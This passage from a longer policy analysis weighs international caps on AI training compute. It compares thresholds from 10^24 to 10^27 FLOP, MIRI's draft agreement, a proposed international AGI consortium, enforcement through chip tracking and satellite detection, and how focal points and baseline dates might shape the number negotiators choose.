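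The forecast for 10^26 is more doubtful. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a very large run. Grok 4's developers pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If other companies concluded that size alone was a poor investment, there may be fewer runs above 10^26 than in either forecast.

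Kumar and Manning also counted models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast for this group is 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change through 2028, because the threshold rises with the largest run. Epoch AI uses a similar definition and expects 11 such models in 2030, though its more extreme scenarios give 3 and 56.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would suit a regulator that wants a steady number of models to examine. It would add little to a cap, because once everyone obeys the cap, the largest run stops growing and the threshold stays fixed. With Grok 4 as the largest run, a cap at a tenth of that run would be a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's count suggests that such a cap would forbid about 15 models a year.

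The developers that use the most training compute are few and come from few countries. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an agreement among only those five would probably not cover most of it.

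### Data centres large enough for a prohibited run

Dozens of AI data centres could probably carry out a 100-day training run at 10^27, which requires 116 MW. In November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, an average of about 159 MW each. Without the five largest by power, the average is 120 MW, still slightly more than the run requires. The five with the most computing power each have the capacity of 769,000 to 1,475,000 H100s and could finish the run in 8 to 15 days if their owners used every chip.

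As recently as September 2024, the world's largest site had the capacity of 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which makes it about as large as the September 2024 record holder. The Huawei site could in principle reach 10^27 FLOP in just under four months.

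A large data centre does not imply a large training run, because operators can divide it among many users and tasks (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, and they would need access wherever the chips were. Two of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in Johor Bahru, so a cap would need Malaysia's cooperation even if no Malaysian company trained large models.

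For smaller sites, the only global figures cover data centres of every kind, many of which hold no AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must lie in between. Inspectors might have to rule out these sites, though probably few could be used to break the cap. The counts may be too low, because the estimate missed some company-owned and Chinese data centres and is three years old.

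| Cap (FLOP) | Known models above it | Developers behind them | Who could train above it | Sites large enough for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Between 33 and a few hundred by mid-2025 | No reliable count | Any organisation with one to several million dollars | 10,000–30,000 data centres of all kinds |
| 10^25 | 33 by mid-2025, perhaps 22 more | 12, in four countries | Large companies and well-funded start-ups | Roughly 1,325–30,000 of all kinds |
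| 10^26 | 3 | 2, both American | Leading AI companies, mainly in the United States and China | 335–1,325 of all kinds |
| 10^27 | None confirmed | – | The five largest American developers, possibly Huawei | Probably dozens of the 99 that Epoch AI tracks |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million. If each matched an H100, these chips could carry out about 174 runs of 10^27 FLOP at the same time, each lasting 100 days, or about 174,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP. No one would use the whole stock this way. Still, inspectors enforcing a 10^27 cap would be looking for a run that uses more than half a percent of the world's AI chips, whereas a 10^24 run needs about one chip in 174,000.

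The number of actors who could break a fixed cap also grows over time. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run of any given size becomes ten times cheaper in a little under six years, and breaking a cap of 10^25 would then cost as much as breaking a cap of 10^24 does now. This calculation excludes improvements in training methods. A treaty that restricted chip production might slow the fall in prices, but negotiators should not assume that the list of capable organisations will stay the same after they sign.

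### Where sites become hard to see

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that two parts of enforcing a cap remain feasible however low it is set. Governments can track new chips from the factory because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors can also monitor chips at known sites, although the cost rises with the number of sites.

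The weak point is finding existing, undeclared chips. Satellite images reliably reveal AI data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, an image classifier recognised every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

The 10 MW limit is uncertain because it rests on a single open study that included only four small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to see more. Company documents and other public records offer another method besides satellites, and Epoch AI used them to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them.

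Locations are harder to establish than owners. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers 15% of the world's chips. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) gives 26%, or the equivalent of 5.2 million H100s, for March 2026. That leaves about 74–85% of the world's AI computing power at sites outside the best public catalogue. Governments might still be able to find it, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites of about 100 MW or more and a treaty would oblige owners to declare the rest.

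The table of chips and days shows which caps would require finding sites too small to spot by satellite. If prohibited runs had to finish within 100 days, a cap of 10^26 would be just about enforceable by satellite, since a run at that level needs 11,600 H100s. If inspectors also had to rule out two-year runs, enforcing the same cap would mean finding sites with 1,600 H100s. Only a cap of 10^27 would then keep the smallest relevant site, with 16,000 H100s, large enough to spot. Caps of 10^24 and 10^25 depend on declarations and chip records in both cases.

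Inspectors may need to search for old chips only once. If governments track all new chips from the start of an agreement, nobody can add to the undeclared stock, and inspectors can work through what remains. This makes a low cap more practical than today's small sites suggest. Governments also have a reason to start early. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so each year of delay leaves inspectors a larger stock to trace.

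### The price of a wider safety margin

Lowering a cap by a factor of ten makes the safety margin last about two years longer if methods improve threefold a year, and one year longer if they improve tenfold. But inspectors must then account for sites a tenth of the size and deal with many more organisations.

The burden on smaller organisations is a serious objection to the lowest caps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the concentration of compute in a few companies as one of the main reasons to base verification on compute. It describes a system in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training, at first only for large runs so as to spare smaller organisations. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, however, a university laboratory or a hospital network with 116 chips would have to let inspectors in, even if it never meant to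 train a language model.

MIRI's draft accepts that drawback because of the danger of setting the cap too high. A compromise would be to keep the cap low but inspect the largest sites most closely, while requiring only registration and occasional checks for small ones. The cap would still bind law-abiding small developers, and inspectors would spend most of their time where a violation could do the most harm. Governments would have to accept that some small violations might go unnoticed, which may be difficult for rivals who already suspect each other of cheating.

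How much those violations matter depends on how far the cap is from the danger point. A site with 10,000 H100s, near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, could perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That would be 86 times a cap of 10^24, but only about a sixth of the amount used to train Grok 4. The same run would be legal under a cap of 10^27.

A low cap can therefore go unenforced at small sites and still keep the largest runs well below today's frontier, provided that inspectors find the large sites. This protection weakens over time. Running for two years, the same site could perform 6.3 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Grok 4's total. If training methods became ten times more efficient in a year, even the 100-day run would then have more effective compute than Grok 4 had.

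## Caps set below today's largest training runs

A cap below the frontier would require developers to train new models with less compute than the largest existing models used. The most developed plan of this kind is MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from May 2026, keeps the same numbers.

### The rules in MIRI's draft

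| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Ban, with a few possible exemptions |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Ban |

The post-training limit is mainly for models that predate the agreement, because the draft counts any further training of those models as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using such models but can stop them from making large improvements. The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1-Zero, which took roughly 6.6 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and more than six times what the draft would allow.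 The draft's definitions do not settle whether successive rounds of training on one model count together. If they don't, a developer could run a hundred rounds of just under 10^22 operations each without asking permission.

Developers would need approval for training runs in the middle band, including a run of 10^22 FLOP, which costs around $10,000. A developer would have to submit its training code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate the run's total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and they would check that it used only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could then ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

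The draft would also prevent developers from lowering their compute total by changing the length of the numbers they train with. Developers can train with numbers of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and an operation on shorter numbers takes less work. Inspectors would count the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

The parties could revise all of these numbers. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This emergency power would allow a quick response to a sudden advance in training methods.

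### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value. But because nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous, it prefers a cap with a wide safety margin.

MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. In late 2025 it did not consider frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but AI companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up AI research, and METR's later assessment of Anthropic has strengthened this part of its case.

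Finally, methods will improve before any agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would take one to two years. A model trained with 10^24 operations will then be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Ho and colleagues tested this effect directly by grouping models whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. Within these groups, the best later models were more capable than the best earlier ones.

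These reasons support a low cap, but not 10^24 specifically. Scher and colleagues chose that number after looking at strong models from 2025 whose training compute was fairly well known: DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24, DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. They did not expect models below that level to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. A cap of 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24 would fit the same reasoning, so negotiators could change the number somewhat without abandoning MIRI's argument.

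Scher and colleagues point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. The comparison is imperfect because those governments destroyed what exceeded the limit, whereas MIRI would let people keep using existing large models. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but means the cap would not lower the world's level of AI ability.

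### What developers could still train

Several well-known models would fit under a cap of 10^24 operations. The full version of GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 and Llama 2 70B about 8 × 10^23, while DeepSeek-V2 is right at the limit. DeepSeek could not have trained V3 as it did, but it could have trained a model of the same size on 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. A developer could also train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens.

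New models trained under the cap could do more than GPT-3 and Llama 2, because the developers of those two models used older methods. Qwen3-4B, which may also fit under the cap, is a better guide. It roughly matched a version of OpenAI's o3-mini when given more computation for each answer. Developers under the cap could therefore still produce useful assistants for writing, programming and answering questions.

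Models trained under such a cap would still fall well short of the frontier. Mertens and colleagues measured how quickly scores on a test of academic knowledge rise with training compute. At the average rate they found, if a model trained with 10^27 operations scored 90%, one trained with the same methods would score about 65% with 10^25 operations and about 46% with 10^24. These figures give only a rough idea of the lost performance, because they apply an average rate across a thousandfold range of compute and the most efficient developers do much better than average.

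The draft would also let the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. The body could allow an exempt project to exceed 10^24 under supervision, or presume approval for one in the monitored band. The United States or China could veto any exemption. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

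The boundary between narrow tools and general assistants may be hard to draw. A model that reads medical scans is clearly a narrow tool, but one that reads the scans, studies the research literature and plans treatment has many of the abilities of a general assistant. Safety evaluations raise a different problem, because if researchers may train a model above the cap to find out whether it is dangerous, they may create the very model the cap is supposed to prevent.

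### An exemption for one international project

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a cap of 10^24, with an exemption for a single project, two years before MIRI, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The current version of their paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), would allow only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to train above the cap. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Companies could train below the cap, but above a lower "danger threshold" they would have to show that their models were safe.

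The paper bases its case for a 10^24 cap on signs that AGI might be near. AI systems already used about as much computing power as some estimates attribute to the human brain, GPT-4 did well on professional exams, and leading researchers expected AGI within years. It also says that most AI development needs far less compute. These points are reasons to act soon, but they do little to show that 10^24 is safer than 10^25 or more reasonable than 10^23.

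A companion treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), puts the danger threshold at 10^21 and has the parties review the cap at least once a year. It is stricter than MIRI's draft in that it bans the possession and use of models above the cap as well as their development. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but doesn't explain how to convert shorter formats. Since developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, a literal reading could leave most of their computation uncounted.

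The treaty text contains no exemption for MAGIC, although a future agency would be responsible for research on "highly powerful" AI. If the ban on possession applied to that agency, it could study only models below the cap. Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban should apply to it.

The case for an exemption is that safety researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them. A project with no competitors could work slowly and stop whenever a test went badly. Miotti also presents such a project as a way to share the benefits of advanced AI once scientists and world leaders have strong evidence that they can build it safely. Without one, a cap could remain for decades because nobody could gather that evidence.

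Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject the idea in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* that nobody has the technical knowledge to build a superintelligence safely and that cooperation cannot supply it, just as a committee of alchemists is no better than one alchemist at turning lead into gold.

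Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the project's leaders would keep refusing risky experiments for decades while scientists promised them cures for cancer. Chernobyl's operators went ahead with the disastrous 1986 test after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession. Two disasters are too few to show how often institutions give way to such pressure, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are less sure about institutions than about AI. Still, a single failure could be fatal here, so the project would need an exceptionally good record.

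The exemption for an international team also weakens the political case for the cap. If no one can control a model above the limit, the team can't either. But if the team could train such models safely, each major government would ask why its own best laboratory had to stop.

In practice, the two camps differ mainly over whether an international development project should exist from the start. Miotti would have MAGIC wait for evidence of safety before building the most powerful systems, and Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. An international project could begin by studying existing frontier models, which would give safety researchers plenty to do without requiring an exemption for new training.

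### The proposal at 10^25

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a cap of 10^25 to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). However, the paper mentions 10^25 as an example of the initial ceilings in regulatory proposals, where exceeding the ceiling triggers closer scrutiny. It does not clearly propose banning training runs above that level.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, though not GPT-4. Negotiators might accept this number more easily because the European Union already uses it. But the EU uses it to identify models that deserve examination, and its place in EU law is not evidence that models just below it would be safe in several years.

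Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest keeping a cap up to date by giving models a broad set of tests and lowering the threshold whenever one reaches a given score with less compute than the previous record. For example, if a new model matched DeepSeek-V3 with only 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, a cap of 10^25 would fall to about 3 × 10^24.

Negotiators using this method would not have to predict progress, but the cap would always lag behind it because someone must train a more efficient model before testers can measure the gain. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that tests can miss dangerous abilities, so they recommend a substantial safety margin.

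### Whether 10^24 is still low enough

MIRI's cap already includes a buffer for better methods. Whether the buffer is large enough depends on how fast methods improve and on when the agreement takes effect. The table's figures are for an agreement that takes effect in late 2027, two years after MIRI published the draft.

| Yearly improvement in methods | A 10^24 run in late 2027 would match a late-2025 run of | Cap needed in late 2027 to match 10^24 in late 2025 |
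|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI thinks the rate may be tenfold or more. The two highest figures come from MIRI's study of how quickly developers catch up with existing models.

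A cap of 10^24 operations still looks low enough to prevent superintelligence. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and was not superintelligent. Even if training methods became 16 times more efficient each year, a run at the cap in late 2027 would have about half of Grok 4's effective compute. At 60 times a year, it would have seven times Grok 4's, but that rate is for reproducing known abilities and doesn't show that a small run could produce something no large run has yet achieved.

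The cap looks much less effective against the spread of automated AI research. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate the field, and frontier models already do part of that work. The faster catch-up rates apply here because other developers would be copying abilities that already exist. If those rates persist, a run at 10^24 could reproduce some of today's research abilities within a few years of the agreement. Negotiators who want to prevent this would have to set a lower cap than MIRI's or slow the improvement in methods.

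Relying only on lowering the cap soon becomes impractical. If the yearly improvement is tenfold, the ban in late 2027 would have to start at 10^22 FLOP, which is only the threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft. If it is 60-fold, the ban would have to start at a level that 16 H100s running at peak speed could reach in about five hours.

### Why a low cap needs limits on research

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke notes that even a compute limit below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues agree, so their draft restricts research as well as training.

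Scher and colleagues worry partly that steady progress will shrink the clusters inspectors have to watch. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single chip within three years, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and would consider it wrong even if it were.

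Sudden progress would be harder to handle than steady improvement, which at least gives governments time to respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could make a cap unsafe before the parties had time to meet. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would be irrelevant.

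Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would need at least some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He points out that a mistake is hard to contain, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. Once someone has used better methods to train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to look for the much smaller clusters running it.

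MIRI's draft would restrict new training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs. It would also cover techniques for spreading training across many small sites, better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Officials would review some of this research and ban the rest. To check compliance, they could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They cite American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated certain information as restricted from the moment it is created.

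But nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas a better training method can be a few pages of code. Barnett adds that states may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors, and that rules for human researchers will matter much less if AI can do the research. The approved list of methods would not undo earlier progress either, since it could include anything developers discovered before the agreement began.

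Research limits might not have to be perfect, because a cap may itself slow progress in methods, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. But their evidence comes from small experiments, so relying on the cap alone would be risky.

### Lost benefits and the breadth of control

Critics object that a low cap would forbid much useful AI. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Reason in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026). The magazine's introduction calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". Anyone who shares Chilson's doubt that superintelligence would be deadly lacks MIRI's main reason for accepting the loss of useful AI.

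MIRI answers that people would keep today's models and could continue to develop narrow tools. This makes the early losses fairly small, because employers and scientists have not yet made full use of the models they have. The losses would grow as those models aged, and narrow tools might not make up for them. In Anthropic's biology trials, the model that saved expert teams so much time was a general one. The same ability could speed up work on both medicines and weapons, so a cap that prevented further gains in one would probably prevent them in the other.

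How much the world loses also depends on how long the cap lasts. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they are prepared for one that lasts decades. They would lift the restrictions after years of success in making AI pursue its intended goals, provided there was also strong protection against misuse. Finke prefers a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Finke warns that developers would have an incentive to meet any condition for lifting the cap only on paper, while others might try to keep the cap after it was no longer needed. A fixed period would force governments to reconsider the cap, though companies could spend that time preparing to expand as soon as it ended.

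The other main objection concerns the power governments would gain. They would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and a cluster of that size is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. They would also question researchers about their work and approve modest training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. They suggest keeping the authority narrow, sharing control between countries and making its use transparent.

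They also argue that the current path is more dangerous for freedom, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, perhaps leaving one to ten people in charge. This is a strong reply to anyone who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to a government that wants to restrain AI with a higher cap and fewer inspections.

A higher cap of 10^26 would let most universities and small companies train without asking permission. It would help researchers who develop better training methods much less, because their discoveries would make that cap less effective too, and governments would still have a reason to restrict their work.

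## Caps set at the current level, and why negotiators might settle there

A government that rejects a cap of 10^24 FLOP might still agree to stop at the size of the largest run so far. No evidence about danger can settle a choice between 3 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, but a treaty has to contain a number. The economist Thomas Schelling found that when many outcomes would be acceptable, people often settle on whichever one stands out.

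### Why a number that stands out can win

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) began with people who had to make matching choices without talking. The American Economic Association recounts that when he asked people how they would meet a stranger in New York, they tended to choose noon at the Grand Central Station clock. He called such a choice a focal point because people converge on it when it stands out to all of them.

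Focal points also worked when the players' interests conflicted. In one game, one player held a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank one. Without talking, the first chose whether to erase the X and the second chose whether to write one. If exactly one X remained, its holder won $3 and the other player $2. Otherwise, neither won anything. Of the 22 players who held the X, 18 kept it, and 14 of the 19 with blank sheets left them blank, even though this let the other player win the bigger prize. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than a change.

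Schelling argued that negotiators need a focal point even when they can talk to each other, because each side would usually concede a little more to save the deal, and each knows this about the other. A side that wants to stand firm needs an answer to the question "If not here, where?" If it has demanded 60%, it can fall back to 50% and hold there, but if it falls to 49%, its opponent will expect it to keep conceding. Similarly, a government that retreated from a cap of 10^24 FLOP to one of 10^25 could plausibly stop there, but one that retreated to 1.3 × 10^25 would struggle to explain why it would go no further.

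Schelling's evidence for open bargaining consists mostly of examples. In the 1940s, for instance, governments considered many formulas for funding a United Nations relief agency and chose a flat 1% of national product. His games used small, informal samples, and he expected focal points to matter less once people could communicate. The theory also assumes that both sides prefer a range of possible agreements to none. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of later experiments, describes bargaining the same way. If the United States would rather have no treaty than a cap of 10^24, it will not accept that cap just because the number is round.

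### The largest run, a round number or a number in law

The size of the largest training run so far is a natural focal point for a cap because there is only one such level, and because a cap there differs in kind from one slightly higher or lower. Schelling thought that agreements reached through partial or haphazard negotiation could not rest on differences of degree alone. Neither side used poison gas in the Second World War, and he doubted that they could have converged on any rule except "no gas", since "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom. Every compute cap is a matter of degree, but "nothing larger than what already exists" comes closest to a rule as simple as "no gas".

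Round numbers narrow the choice of cap but don't settle it. In another of Schelling's games, players had to find each other using a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Powers of ten have the same weakness as the crossroads, because there are several to choose from. A cap could be set at 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27.

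They are popular all the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals with compute thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge sets a higher limit, forbidding all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 is thought to have used.

Numbers already in law have the advantage of precedent, which Schelling believed often carries far more weight than its logic deserves. But there are two such numbers, 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California, and both trigger duties without banning anything. Scholefield and colleagues note that treaty proposals generally choose lower thresholds than these laws, so precedent has had little influence on the people drafting the proposals.

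Whoever prepares the papers for the talks may influence which number stands out. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without talking, and most of them chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the tax equally, because the extra facts made income less conspicuous. Delegates who receive a short list of training runs will probably focus on the largest. If they receive a hundred pages on benchmarks, algorithmic efficiency and rival counting methods, they may choose a power of ten instead.

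### The GPT-4 line of 2023

Campaigners have already called for a limit at the current level. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

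GPT-4 was an excellent focal point, since everyone following AI knew about it and nothing available to the public was clearly better. But the letter gave no FLOP figure for GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI had not published one. "More powerful" could also mean either trained with more compute or more capable.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced nine months after the letter, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than twice as much as GPT-4. It estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 22 times as much as GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list included 14 models with higher estimates than GPT-4's, though a few are too close to GPT-4's to be sure those models used more compute.

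Developers also learned to surpass GPT-4 with less compute. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 outscored the original GPT-4 on standard tests with about a sixth of the training compute. A cap at GPT-4's training compute would have allowed V3, even though a ban on models more capable than GPT-4 would have forbidden it. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold that includes abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the group admits that such abilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

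Later appeals have moved away from naming a model. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In a July 2026 open letter, AI company employees asked for help building the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Even with those tools, governments would have to decide at what level to stop.

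### What a freeze would offer

A freeze at the current level would let developers keep all their existing models. So would MIRI's much lower cap, but a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could not train a replacement of the same size once its best model became outdated or turned out to have a serious flaw. Under a freeze, it could train that replacement with fresh data and safer methods, and customers would notice little change at first. Ministers could also explain a freeze to voters in one sentence, without mentioning floating-point operations.

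Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, should also make it easier to agree on a cap at the current level. If a tenfold cut in permitted compute would cost a company as much as a tenfold increase would earn it, executives who feel losses twice as strongly as gains will fight the cut twice as hard as they fight for the increase. But this argument depends on what they regard as already theirs. A company that has borrowed billions to build data centres for much larger runs may see that growth as already paid for, and so experience a freeze as a loss.

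The American–Soviet SALT talks, which led to a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, are an arms-control precedent for such a cap. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes them as a case where the side slightly behind preferred a freeze to an open race.

### A level that is secret and rising

To freeze training at the current level, negotiators would have to establish what that level is. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP by June 2027, notes that the exact figures for most frontier models are often proprietary. Estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of about sixty. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the growth estimate that Mertens and colleagues relied on implies about 4 ×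 10^27.

| Possible meaning of "the current level" | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Chinese run with an estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores of GLM-4-Plus |
| Largest known run anywhere | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
| Claude Mythos | 10^27 | One researcher's guess |
| Largest run today if the long-run trend held | More than 4 × 10^27 | Fivefold yearly growth since Grok 4 |
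| Largest run after two more years of that trend | About 10^29 | Fivefold yearly growth |

Secrecy also changes how the parties bargain. Under most arms limits, a party gains by understating what it has, but when the largest past run sets the cap, a developer that wants room to grow gains by overstating its own. A developer that has secretly done the largest run may have to accept a cap below the compute its best model used unless it discloses the run, which would raise the cap for its rivals too and show them how much compute the model needed.

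Delegates might settle on 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the published estimate for Grok 4, even if several of them suspected that the real frontier was now higher. Each side has to know that the other recognises a focal point, so a secret training run cannot serve as one.

The largest training run did not necessarily produce the most capable model, as Grok 4 showed. Epoch AI says OpenAI used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 partly because of market pressure, and notes that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A cap at the size of the largest run freezes only the developer that holds the record, while all others, including the company with the best methods, may still increase their runs up to the cap.

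The same problem arises between countries. GLM-4-Plus was trained with about 7% as much compute as Grok 4, so on these figures a single worldwide cap at Grok 4's level would let Chinese developers increase their training compute 14-fold while the American leader could not increase its own. Separate national caps at current levels would preserve the American lead, and Beijing has little reason to accept that.

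At fivefold yearly growth, the compute used in the largest training run doubles about every five months. If governments agreed in principle to stop at "the current level" and took two years to finish the text, that level would be 16 to 36 times higher when they signed, given Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold growth a year. A government that wanted a high cap could therefore get one by prolonging the negotiations.

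### The rush before a baseline date

Negotiators could try to set the cap at the size of the largest training run completed by a baseline date. A future date would reward anyone who trained a larger model before then, because they would keep the model and have a higher cap afterwards. A cap set at a fixed number would also encourage last-minute runs if it took effect on a future date, but those runs would not raise it.

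The race could raise the cap a long way in a short time. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A single run using the whole site for six months could reach 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP, 57 times the estimate for Grok 4. A company could also pad a run with computation that added little to the model's ability. At $2 per chip-hour, another 10^27 FLOP would cost roughly $560 million. Companies might hesitate to pay for a higher cap that their rivals would share, but a government that wanted one could cover the cost.

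A past date removes this incentive, because nobody can change what they had trained by then. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adopted in 1997, generally measured countries' emissions against 1990, so governments could not earn a looser target by polluting more during the talks. But the choice of year also favored countries such as Russia, whose emissions had collapsed after 1990, leaving it with a large surplus of permits.

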